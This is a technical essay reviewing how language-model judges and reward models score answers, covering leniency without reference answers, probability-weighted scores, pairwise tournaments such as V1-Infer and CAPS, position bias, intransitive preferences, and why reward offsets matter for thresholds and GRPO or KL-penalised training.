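The generosity of language model judges is easiest to show on questions with known answers. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, first tested how much the judge models knew about the task they would grade. They then had the models grade answers with and without the correct answer in the prompt, and varied where it appeared. In three languages, judges without the correct answer tended to accept wrong ones. Adding it reversed as many as 85 per cent of the verdicts in some settings, though the typical effect was smaller. On the subset that people checked, the reversed verdicts generally agreed with the human annotators.

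*Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls a similar tendency "agreeableness bias". AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the research group's own summary, describes an experiment in which 14 models judged feedback that models had written on 366 buggy Python programs. Most of the judges reliably accepted good feedback but rarely rejected bad feedback. They only had to decide whether the feedback was valid, so the result can't be explained by scores crowding at the top of a rating scale.

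A judge that accepts nearly every answer might have a lenient threshold or might be unable to tell good answers from bad. Being stricter may help if it passes 95 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, but if it passes 95 per cent of both, its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* presents evidence that removing the answer key makes judges both more lenient and less able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

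In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, to answer open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and to grade the answers. For twelve of the questions, these six judges graded the same answers with the full marking scheme, with only the official answer, and with neither. Lin measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the judges or chance.

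Removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference, with a reliability of 0.880 before and 0.888 after. Removing the official answer as well cut reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. The typical gap between stronger and weaker answers shrank to about two thirds of what it had been. The judges' reasoning effort, which had barely affected the scores until then, began to affect them more.

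Lin also explains why a low reliability can mislead. Suppose the answers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the judges' errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The reliability is then 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. If the scores' standard deviation is only 0.05 and the errors stay the same size, the reliability falls to 0.2. Roughly this happened on six other questions whose sources published no marking scheme. The judges disagreed about as much as usual, but the standard deviation of the answers' scores was only 0.043, compared with 0.22 to 0.28 elsewhere. The judges' repeated ratings were also the most stable in the study, because a judge that gives every answer 85 per cent gives the same score each time. These questions were mostly essays and translations, which may get similar marks anyway, so the comparison on the same twelve questions is better evidence.

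Without an answer key, a judge has to know the answer or work it out. *SoK* (2026), a review of grading in law, reports that judges without a reference agree with experts only on questions they can answer themselves. When open models graded German criminal-law cases with no sample solution or marking scheme, their scores barely correlated with expert marks. A judge that can't solve a problem has little to go on except whether the answer looks right, which doesn't separate a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

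Giving a judge a reference doesn't always help. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on right and wrong answers, so guessing scores 0.5. On 500 pairs of answers, the judge scored 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the correct answer. Some of that last gain is almost automatic, because a right answer largely repeats the reference. For summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, the reference led the judge to flag error-free sentences, although the size of this effect depended on the scoring method. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that on short-answer questions, judges give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits.

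### What the printed score leaves out

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and before each one it gives a probability to every token that could come next. When a judge is about to write a score, these include a probability for each grade. If the judge always writes the most likely grade, the score doesn't show how likely each grade was.

Suppose the judge has these probabilities for two answers:

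| Answer | 7 | 8 | 9 | Printed score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 8 | 8.25 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 8 | 7.65 |

The printed scores tie. To get the mean, one multiplies each grade by its probability and adds the results:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_k k\,p(k)$$

For A, the mean is 0.70 + 4.40 + 3.15 = 8.25. The mean separates the answers because it also uses the probabilities of the grades the judge didn't print. As an answer gets slightly better, probability can move gradually from 7 towards 9, which raises the mean. The printed score stays at 8 until another grade becomes more likely, then jumps by a whole point.

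Drawing a grade at random from each distribution would be a poor substitute for the mean. A would score higher than B in 55 per cent of draws, tie in 36 per cent and score lower in 9 per cent. Averaging many draws would approach the mean, but the probabilities from a single call are enough to calculate it.

Wang and colleagues found that the mean beat the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, benchmarks and ways of judging. For isolated scores without a written explanation, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent. On the reasoning questions, accuracy rose by 7.7 points for GPT-4o and 17.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

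Nearly all of the overall gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely grades tied in 17 per cent of pairs, and comparing means gave the right answer in 72 per cent of those. A tie counts as half right, so breaking ties adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points.

This also helps explain why a longer scale didn't reduce GPT-4o's ties. With 99 grades, rounding the mean to the nearest grade left only 3 per cent of pairs tied, far fewer than taking the most likely grade did. The distribution contained finer distinctions than the most likely grade could show, but not all of them were useful. When the rounded means tied, the unrounded means were right only 53 per cent of the time.

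Taking a mean treats the step from 7 to 8 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, which an ordinal scale doesn't justify. Wang and colleagues also tried a rule that uses only the order of the grades. It takes the chance that a random grade for A is higher than one for B and subtracts the chance of the reverse. In the example, this gives 0.55 − 0.09, or about 0.46 in favour of A. The rule was almost as accurate as the mean, at 87.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 78.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, so the benefit hardly depends on treating the steps as equal.

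Asking the judge to explain itself before scoring can discard the information in its score distribution. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers in isolation, explaining first reduced the distribution's average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length. Once the judge has written that a program contains a bug, the score is mostly settled, even if the judge could easily have written a different explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy using the mean was 72.7 per cent with an explanation and 79.3 per cent without one. Sampling several explanations and averaging their scores can recover some of the lost spread, and Whitehouse and colleagues found that this reduced ties in their trained judges' scores.

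### Yes-or-no questions and latent probes

Girrbach and colleagues tested two other ways of getting a finer score. The simpler one asks the judge whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "yes". On pairs of answers, both this probability and the mean generally matched or beat printed scores from 1 to 10, by up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy. But the probabilities of "yes" clustered near 0 and 1 and matched graded human ratings less well. The clustering harms a graded scale more than a choice between candidates, because an answer at 0.99 still ranks above one at 0.98.

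The other method, a latent probe, doesn't use the judge's output at all. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe takes the list $z$ from one layer, at the point where the score would come next, and in its simplest form computes

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot z + b$$

which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$. The weights come from training on examples with known labels, and the judge itself stays unchanged.

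A probe can help when the activations distinguish good answers from bad ones but the probabilities of the grades don't. Prometheus, a model trained to give ratings in one format, failed when Girrbach and colleagues asked for only a number or a "yes", yet a probe on its activations still gave useful scores. Probes also helped with Qwen3 14B, whose probabilities for the grades were a poor guide to quality. A probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use one on a judge that gives them only text.

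### What the remedies can fix

The mean is finer than the printed score, but it still has no known zero, because it includes the same bias in the judge's scoring. Suppose that answer A, with its mean of 8.25, is a program for a string problem, B is one for a graph problem, and the judge scores string programs one point higher than equally good graph programs. By the standard for graph problems, A would have scored 7.25, which is below B's 7.65.

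| Remedy | Missing offset | Shift with context | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer scale | No | No | Only if the judge can tell the tied answers apart |
| Mean of the score probabilities | No | No | Yes, if the probability is spread over several grades |
| Average of repeated ratings | No | No, it reduces only random variation | Yes, if the ratings vary |
| Contrastive decoding | No | Partly, for changes in the permitted range | Partly, where a favourite number causes the ties |
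| PRISM's correction | No, its ranking tests use scores centred within each prompt or article | Partly, for attributes the judge over- or underweights | Partly, by adding finer differences |
| Latent probe | Only if the training labels share a zero | Only for contexts like those in training | Yes |
| Reference answer | Partly, where one answer is correct | Partly, by making judges agree more | Yes, if it separates right from wrong |

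Uncorrected ratings still carry some information across prompts. Girrbach and colleagues compared judges' scores with ratings by people or GPT-4 on five benchmarks with many different prompts. For the stronger judges, both the printed scores from 1 to 10 and the means had average correlations of nearly 0.6 with those ratings. Correlations that high would be unlikely if each prompt had a large and arbitrary offset, unless they came mostly from differences between answers to the same prompt. But some of the agreement could come from shared rating habits, such as being generous on the same kinds of question, since the people and GPT-4 were also using rating scales.

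## Do comparisons pick better answers than isolated scores?

When a model chooses among its own attempts at one programming or maths problem, comparisons have usually beaten isolated scores by roughly 3 to 12 percentage points. Comparison may not explain the whole gap, because the isolated judge in these experiments rated each answer only once. Comparisons can also do worse than isolated scores when answers differ more in style than in quality.

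### How the tournament works

Singh and colleagues call their tournament V1-Infer. Comparing every pair among 16 programs would take 120 calls to the judge, so V1-Infer makes at most 48 and chooses which pairs to compare as it goes.

In each call the judge reads two programs, writes out its reasoning and rates both from 1 to 10. The program with the higher rating wins, and the verdict gets a weight of

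$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ 0.1\right)$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two ratings. A win by 9 to 3 has a weight of 0.67 and a win by 6 to 5 has a weight of 0.11. The score of program $i$ is then its weighted win rate,

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. A program that wins 9 to 3, ties once and loses 5 to 6 scores (0.67 + 0.05)/(0.67 + 0.1 + 0.11), or 0.82.

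The tournament has two phases. In the coverage phase, every program first plays one randomly chosen opponent. Each program that has met fewer than two opponents then plays the program with the closest score. This takes about 16 comparisons for 16 programs and keeps one unlucky verdict from determining a program's result.

The remaining comparisons follow the Swiss system, which chess tournaments use to match players with similar records. V1-Infer sorts the programs by score and works down the list, pairing each program with whichever of the next eight has the closest score. It then updates the scores and repeats. A budget of 48 comparisons allows about four such rounds.

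Close contests are the most informative under the Bradley-Terry model. If one program beats another with probability $p$, a single comparison provides $p(1-p)$ units of statistical information about the gap between their utilities. This is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. With a real judge, though, irrelevant features are also most likely to decide the verdict in close contests.

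The weighted win rate also doesn't account for opponents' strength. Two programs with the same results get the same score even if one played only the leaders. Fitting Bradley-Terry utilities to the verdicts would correct for this. This correction matters more as the Swiss phase goes on, because strong programs increasingly meet each other.

### What the tournament gained

The table shows how many percentage points Singh and colleagues gained by using V1-Infer instead of isolated scores to choose among 16 answers.

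| Benchmark | Problems | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 165 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench-v5 (programming) | 279 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition maths) | 30 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

On CodeContests, GPT-OSS-20B improved from 66.06 to 73.33 per cent, solving 12 more problems. The 10-point gain on HMMT is only three problems, so the agreement between benchmarks is more convincing than the gain on any one benchmark.

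Comparisons helped on the problem where the isolated judge gave twelve programs a 10. Only four programs were correct, and the judge gave one of those a 3, so a random pick from the twelve would have succeeded at most one time in four. In the tournament, three of the top four programs were correct, including the winner.

Singh and colleagues also tested software repair on 300 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each issue and then chose one, seeing only the issue and the patches. It resolved 33.3 per cent of the issues when it compared patches and 28.3 per cent when it scored each patch in isolation. Always taking the first patch resolved 26.3 per cent. In one example, the isolated judge chose a patch that added help text about the duration format but left the wrong format in the error message that the issue complained about. The omission was easier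 to notice next to a patch that fixed both.

The tournament helped most on hard problems. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench-v6, GPT-OSS-20B was right 40.2 per cent of the time without selection and 63.9 per cent with V1-Infer. The 23.7-point gain compares V1-Infer with no selection, so it overstates the advantage over isolated scoring.

In an independent study, *CAPS*, Lin, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested four models on five benchmarks. Both V1-Infer and their own method, CAPS, beat isolated scoring in all 20 combinations. On average, the first answer was right 37.7 per cent of the time, the answer with the highest isolated score 40.6 per cent, V1-Infer's choice 46.5 per cent and CAPS's choice 48.2 per cent.

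CAPS reduces how much the judge has to read by showing it only part of each answer at first. It merges duplicates, then narrows 16 programs to eight through pairwise comparisons that show the judge about 20 lines of each program. It narrows the eight to four by comparing complete programs, then compares every pair of the four finalists. CAPS may bring back an eliminated program for the final round if its score was close to the weakest finalist's. On programming problems, the judge read about a quarter as much text as in V1-Infer.

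The judge in CAPS chooses between two programs and marks its confidence as high or low, without scoring either one. Comparisons can therefore pick better answers than isolated scores even when the judge gives no numerical ratings.

Neither isolated scoring nor comparison comes close to always finding a correct answer when there is one. On LiveCodeBench-v5, GPT-OSS-20B's first program was correct for 49.8 per cent of problems, and at least one of its 16 programs was correct for 73.5 per cent. Isolated scoring achieved 13 per cent of the gain possible from choosing among the 16, V1-Infer 36 per cent and CAPS half.

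The two papers report effects in the same direction but very different accuracies. With GPT-OSS-20B on CodeContests, isolated scoring got 66.1 per cent in one and 24.5 per cent in the other, although both used 165 problems, 16 answers and the same rating prompt. Lin and colleagues also ran V1-Infer with a smaller Swiss window and a lower minimum weight than Singh and colleagues did.

The two studies also differ on random pairing. On LiveCodeBench-v6, Singh and colleagues got 72.5 per cent with random pairs and 76.3 per cent when V1-Infer chose the pairs. Lin and colleagues found that 48 random comparisons made almost no difference, with results within two points of taking the first answer in all six combinations they tested.

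That is hard to reconcile with the judge's accuracy. Lin and colleagues report that Qwen3-14B, judging complete programs from LiveCodeBench-v6, picked the correct one in 76.5 per cent of the V1-Infer comparisons between a correct and a wrong program. Suppose one program in 16 is correct, each is compared with six others at random, and the judge has the same accuracy here, with independent errors. The correct program should then rank first about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a random pick. Perhaps the judge picks a few wrong programs in nearly every comparison, but that should hurt V1-Infer as well.

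### What the isolated judge wasn't allowed to do

Singh and colleagues also compared the methods at an equal budget of 64 model calls, including both the calls that wrote answers and those that judged them. Averaged over the programming benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct got about 33 per cent with isolated scores and 45 per cent with the tournament.

But the isolated judge rated each of 32 programs once, while the tournament's judge read each of 16 programs six times on average. Six isolated ratings for each of the 16 programs would have been a useful extra baseline.

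Averaging six ratings would at least break many of the ties, which seem to have been common. On SWE-bench Lite, the isolated judge's choices resolved only about six more issues than always taking the first patch. In all three published examples where only the tournament chose a working patch, the isolated judge had chosen the first patch and ranked the patches mostly in numerical order. Breaking ties in favour of the earliest patch would produce that pattern.

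Averaging also reduces random error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to rate the same answers 50 times each. Repeated ratings of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the mean scores of two answers to the same question typically differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If the true gap is 0.36 points and we ignore rounding, one rating of each answer gives the right order 66 per cent of the time, and averaging six ratings of each raises this to 85 per cent.

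Yagubyan estimates that 44.7 per cent of the variance in isolated scores was noise of this kind. Yagubyan attributes the rest to real differences in quality, but the rest would also include any tendency to score some questions more generously than others.

Averaging can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. In the earlier example of one good program among fifteen bad ones, averaging four ratings raised the good program's chance of coming first from 59 to about 97 per cent, because all the error was random. If half the error variance came instead from a fixed misjudgement of each program, averaging six ratings would raise that chance only to about 78 per cent, and no number of ratings would raise it above 83 per cent.

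Using the mean of the judge's score probabilities takes less compute than asking six times, and it broke most of GPT-4o's ties in experiments by Wang and colleagues. It may help less here because the judge explains its reasoning before giving a score. Averaging ratings from several separately written explanations seems more promising. It would probably close some of the 12-point gap, but how much depends on how often the judge repeats its mistakes, which these experiments don't measure.

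### Training a model to compare

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct jointly to write programs and compare them, a method they call V1-PairRL. For each problem, the model wrote four programs and made four judgements, and it was rewarded for both. A second model, V1-PointRL, had the same training except that it rated programs in isolation.

The pairwise model scored 6.5 to 7.3 points higher than the isolated model on all three programming benchmarks. But it used twice as many judge calls to choose among its programs, and it wrote better programs. On CodeContests, its programs were about 6 points better before any selection, which accounts for most of its 7.3-point lead.

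V1-PairRL also outperforms a model that learned only to write programs through ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows the lead in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Neither model selects | Both use the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench-v5 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| LiveCodeBench-v6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| CodeContests | 8.7 | 8.9 |

The trained model's lead barely changed when both models used the tournament. It should have grown if the training had made the model much better at comparing programs. Singh and colleagues conclude that the training created new ability rather than just making the model suit the tournament. The figures fit that conclusion if the ability is writing programs, but they are weak evidence that the model got better at selecting them.

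Singh and colleagues trained the model to compare only pairs with at least one correct program. Rewarding it for judging two wrong programs risked teaching it to write empty ones, which are easy to recognise as wrong. This restriction may have limited what the model learned about comparing, because a tournament can include many pairs of wrong programs. If four of 16 programs are correct, 66 of the 120 possible pairs contain two wrong ones.

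### Comparisons magnify small differences

The strongest results in favour of isolated scores come from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025). They had answers rewritten to be more assertive, wordy or flattering, with instructions to leave the content unchanged, and measured how often this changed a judge's preference.

One experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, to test which of two answers each judge preferred before and after the losing answer was rewritten. When the judges compared the two answers directly, their preference changed in about 35 per cent of cases. When they scored each answer alone from 1 to 7, it changed in only about 9 per cent. All four judges, two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

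A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its preference, so a low rate of change doesn't prove that a judge is good. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the better answer was known. Each prompt contained three formatting rules that software could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. One answer followed all three rules, and the other broke one, two or three of them. Pairwise comparisons and isolated scores both usually identified the better answer. Rewriting the worse answer to sound assertive sharply reduced pairwise accuracy when that answer broke only one or two rules, but it hardly changed the accuracy of isolated scores.

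Suppose a judge values an answer at $q + b$, where $q$ is its quality and $b$ is a bonus of 0.1 points for an assertive tone. If the judge compares two equally good answers and only one is assertive, the assertive one always wins. If the judge rates the answers separately and rounds to whole numbers, the bonus changes a score only when it moves the value across a rounding boundary. This happens about 10 per cent of the time if the unrounded values are spread evenly between boundaries.

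But rounding would hide a real difference of 0.1 points just as often. Isolated scores may therefore be robust partly because they are coarse, which also makes them poor at choosing among similar programs.

The tie rates in another of their tests fit this explanation. When Tripathi and colleagues showed the judges pairs of answers that followed the formatting rules equally well, isolated scores tied 85 to 93 per cent of the time, but the judges called a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of comparisons. (The scores were means weighted by the judge's probabilities, so exact ties would be rare without rounding or near-certainty about one grade.) Declaring a winner between equally good answers harms a leaderboard. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in the pairwise ranking but less in the ranking based on isolated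 scores. But in best-of-N selection, choosing arbitrarily between two equally good answers does no harm.

Formatting rules also suit isolated scoring unusually well, because a judge can count paragraphs without seeing another answer. It's harder to tell from one program alone that a much faster method exists, so both sets of results may be correct for their own tasks.

Appearances can also mislead a judge comparing code. In one SWE-bench example, the isolated judge chose a small, correct patch, while the tournament chose one that changed two files and broke something else. Singh and colleagues suggest that the more complicated patch looked more thorough when the judge saw the two side by side.

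### Verdicts that change on a second run

A judge may also contradict itself when it sees the same pair again. Yagubyan ran 50 comparisons on each of 29 questions, with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, averaged 13.6 per cent across two judges.

If a judge picks one answer in 86.4 per cent of runs and the other in the remaining 13.6 per cent, a second run would change the verdict about 23.5 per cent of the time, not 13.6 per cent. The verdict changes when exactly one of the two runs picks the usual winner, which has a probability of 2 × 0.864 × 0.136.

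Flip rates on individual questions also varied widely around the average. Each judge had a flip rate above 20 per cent on eight of the 29 questions, and one judge reached 56 per cent on a reasoning task (a rate above 50 per cent was possible because judges could also declare a tie). But the median was 4 per cent for one judge and 6 per cent for the other, and on about three questions in ten a judge gave the same verdict all 50 times.

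Yagubyan argues that forced choices exaggerate differences, because the judges picked winners even when the isolated scores of the two answers barely differed. Saturation is another possible explanation, since the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for the better answer to score higher. A verdict that comes out the same 50 times in a row is not random, although it could still reflect a consistent bias.

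The significance test doesn't settle the matter either. It found no reliable overall difference between the scores of GPT-4o-mini's and GPT-4o's answers, but that could happen even if each model wrote clearly better answers to half of the questions.

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict makes unstable verdicts more reliable, but it can take many repetitions. A single comparison matched the majority of 50 in 86.6 per cent of cases, and a majority vote of 11 was needed to reach 95 per cent. On the 15 least stable questions, even 50 votes weren't enough to reach that level reliably. Setting the model's randomness to zero reduced the average flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Stable verdicts can still depend on how the instructions are worded. When Yagubyan rephrased them without changing their meaning, the majority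 verdict changed in 5 of 20 tests.

### Position bias

Only a comparison can favour an answer for appearing first or second. To include this in the Bradley-Terry model, we can add a constant $b$ to the utility gap when item $i$ comes first:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j + b)}}$$

If $b$ is 1, the first of two equally good answers wins 73 per cent of the time. An answer with a utility lead of 0.5 wins 82 per cent of comparisons when it is shown first but only 38 per cent when it is shown second. Averaging the two orders gives 60 per cent, close to the 62 per cent it would win without the bias.

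A judge without randomness picks whichever answer comes first if the gap in utility is smaller than $b$, so the two orders give opposite verdicts. Counting these contradictions as ties prevents position from determining the winner, but the judge must read every pair twice. Tripathi and colleagues combined the judge's probabilities from both orders. They excluded GPT models, partly because those models had a strong position bias and partly because their probabilities were unavailable.

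The pseudocode for V1-Infer's Swiss phase lists the higher-ranked program first in each pair and never swaps them. If the judge sees them in that order, a preference for the first program would repeatedly help the higher-ranked programs. Randomising the order would remove this advantage on average, but with six comparisons per program, about one program in nine would still be listed first at least five times.

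Position bias is also easy to confuse with other preferences. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72 per cent of questions. But GPT-4o-mini itself wrote every answer A, and Yagubyan randomised the order of presentation. The figure may therefore reflect a preference for GPT-4o-mini's writing, as Yagubyan partly acknowledges.

### When preferences go round in a circle

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For a utility scale to fit these preferences, all three gaps $u_A - u_B$, $u_B - u_C$ and $u_C - u_A$ would have to be positive. But their sum is

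$$(u_A - u_B) + (u_B - u_C) + (u_C - u_A) = 0$$

and three positive numbers can't add up to zero. This rules out every utility scale, even one that claims only to put the answers in order.

Even a careful judge can have such preferences, which are called intransitive. For example, a judge might compare three programs in pairs on readability, speed and brevity, and prefer whichever program is better on two of those three qualities.

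| Program | Readability | Speed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Program A beats B on readability and speed, B beats C on readability and brevity, and C beats A on speed and brevity. A judge that added up the ratings would give each program a 6. Isolated scores can't form a cycle, because numbers always have an order, but that order may still be wrong.

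Tripathi and colleagues used answers from the UltraFeedback dataset to look for cases where a judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. They found such cases in 10.8 per cent of samples with Llama-3-8B and 7.6 per cent with Llama-3-70B.

Chance can produce rates this low even when the underlying preferences are transitive. If three answers have Bradley-Terry utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and a judge compares each pair once, the verdicts form a cycle 12.7 per cent of the time. If the answers are equally good, that rises to 25 per cent. Demonstrating a real cycle requires either repeating each comparison and showing that all three preferences hold more than half the time, or using a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same pair.

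Cycles make a tournament's result depend on its schedule. If the three best programs, A, B and C, form a cycle, the winner may be whichever one avoided the opponent that beats it. CAPS removes this luck by having all the finalists play each other, but if the finalists form a cycle, only the judge's confidence can separate them.

Showing the judge all the answers at once doesn't reliably solve the problem. Tripathi and colleagues asked models to rank three answers, then replaced one and asked again. The order of the other two reversed in 7 to 17 per cent of cases, depending on the model and where the replaced answer appeared.

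### Choosing a format

Comparisons have worked best when the system has several serious attempts at one problem and must submit one, even though the judge struggles to tell whether any is right. Isolated scores are safer when an explicit criterion can be checked within a single answer, or when the writer might gain from sounding confident. They also suit cases where it is useful to know that two answers are equally good, which a pairwise judge can show only if it declares ties.

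A system can also use isolated scores to make a shortlist and comparisons to choose from it. In all five of the programming examples that Singh and colleagues describe in detail, the isolated judge's top eight, counting every program tied for a place, included at least one correct program. Choosing by isolated scores alone gave a wrong program in four of those examples. Five hand-picked problems can't show how often a shortlist would work, and where nearly every program gets a 10, it would eliminate almost nothing.

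## When can reward scores be compared across prompts or models?

Developers use reward models to choose among answers to one prompt, but also to pick training examples from thousands of prompts or decide whether an answer is good enough to send. These last two uses require scores from different prompts to share a zero. We can test whether a use is safe by changing the scores in ways that are still consistent with the comparison data and checking whether the result changes.

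Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and consider

$$r'(x,y) = a(x)\,r(x,y) + c(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is positive. The offset $c(x)$ moves the zero for each prompt, and the factor $a(x)$ changes the unit. Comparisons within prompts leave $c(x)$ free, and the Bradley-Terry model fixes $a(x)$ only by assuming that judges are equally noisy on every prompt.

| Use of the scores | Survives $c(x)$? | Survives $a(x)$? |
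|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection for one prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Share of prompts on which one model's answer outscores another's | Yes | Yes |
| Training on rewards minus their group mean | Yes | No |
| Training on rewards minus their group mean, divided by their standard deviation | Yes | Yes |
| Best policy under training with a penalty for drift | Yes | No |
| Two models' mean scores on the same prompts | Yes | No |
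| Two models' mean scores on different prompts | No | No |
| Accepting answers above a fixed threshold | No | No |
| Sampling until an answer reaches a fixed score | No | No |
| Keeping the top answers from a pool of many prompts | No | No |
| Choosing one prompt's answer by the average of several reward models | Yes | No |
| Choosing one prompt's answer by the minimum of several reward models | No | No |

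(In the last two rows, each reward model has its own $a(x)$ and $c(x)$.)

In the earlier example, the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 on prompt A and 5, 4 and 3 on prompt B, so the top three of the six answers are all from B. Subtracting 6 from B's rewards turns them into −1, −2 and −3, and the top three are then all from A. With the original rewards, a rule that accepts scores of at least 2.5 would accept every answer on B and none on A. After the subtraction, it would accept none on either prompt. A system that samples until an answer reaches 2.5 would, with the original rewards, stop at once on B but might never stop on A.

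These problems arise because the change differs between prompts. If $a$ and $c$ are the same for every prompt, the same answers stay at the top of the pool, and a threshold still works after conversion to the new scale.

Comparing two models' average scores is safer when both answer the same prompts, because each prompt's offset adds equally to both averages. But differences in scale between prompts can still change which model comes out ahead. If one model leads by 1 point on prompt A and trails by 1.5 on prompt B, it is behind by 0.25 on average. If the scale on prompt A were doubled, its lead there would be 2 points and it would be ahead by 0.25 on average.

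Even within one prompt, if answers are ranked by their minimum score across several reward models, rescaling or shifting one model's scores can change which answer wins. Developers may use the minimum so that an answer can't succeed by exploiting one model's mistake. Suppose the first reward model gives two answers 30 and 10, and the second gives them 0.10 and 0.15. The second model's score is always lower, so the second answer wins and the first model's scores have no effect. Multiplying the second model's scores by 200 makes them 20 and 30, so the minimums become 20 and 10 and the first answer wins. Adding 50 to the second model's scores instead would also make the first answer win.

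### Training on the scores

GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and converts their rewards to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \varepsilon}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation. The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, set it to 0.0001.

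Subtracting the mean removes the offset $c(x)$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale $a(x)$ almost exactly. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.82, so they become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Rewards of 5, 4 and 3 become the same three values, as do rewards of 20, 10 and 0.

The division can exaggerate small differences, because rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 also become about 1.21, 0 and −1.21. The reward model may use a smaller unit on that prompt, or the three answers may be almost equally good. GRPO treats both cases alike, so it can update the model as strongly for a trivial difference as for an important one.

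Many training methods also apply the drift penalty described earlier for DPO, usually in the form of the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ and a reference model $p_0$, the best policy is

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

When $r$ is replaced with $a(x)r + c$, adding $c$ multiplies every answer's weight by the same $e^{c/\beta}$, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The factor $a(x)$ remains and has the same effect as replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/a(x)$, so each prompt effectively has its own penalty.

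For example, suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the first has a reward 1 point higher, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy gives the first answer 73 per cent of the time. If the rewards on that prompt are multiplied by three, the gap becomes 3 points and the best policy gives the first answer 95 per cent of the time, even though neither answer has changed.

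Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward still identifies the good answer. This is correct for best-of-N selection, but correct ranking isn't enough for training with a drift penalty. Tripling the rewards preserves their order, yet it can raise the trained model's probability of choosing the better of two answers from 73 to 95 per cent.

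### Where a trained model's offset comes from

A trained reward model still has a definite offset for each prompt. To see how training arrives at it, suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features,

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

A Bradley-Terry training step on a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ moves the weights $w$ only along the difference between the answers' features, $\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)$. Prompt length is the same for both answers, so this difference is zero for that feature and the comparisons never change its weight. A weight that starts at 0.3 stays there, unless regularisation gradually shrinks it to zero. A weight of 0.3 and a weight of zero would fit the comparisons equally well, but with 0.3, every answer to a long prompt gets a higher score.

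Features that differ between answers also contribute to the offset. If careful reasoning wins comparisons, a prompt whose answers are all carefully reasoned will get high scores throughout, because the model scores careful reasoning as if it were worth the same on every prompt.

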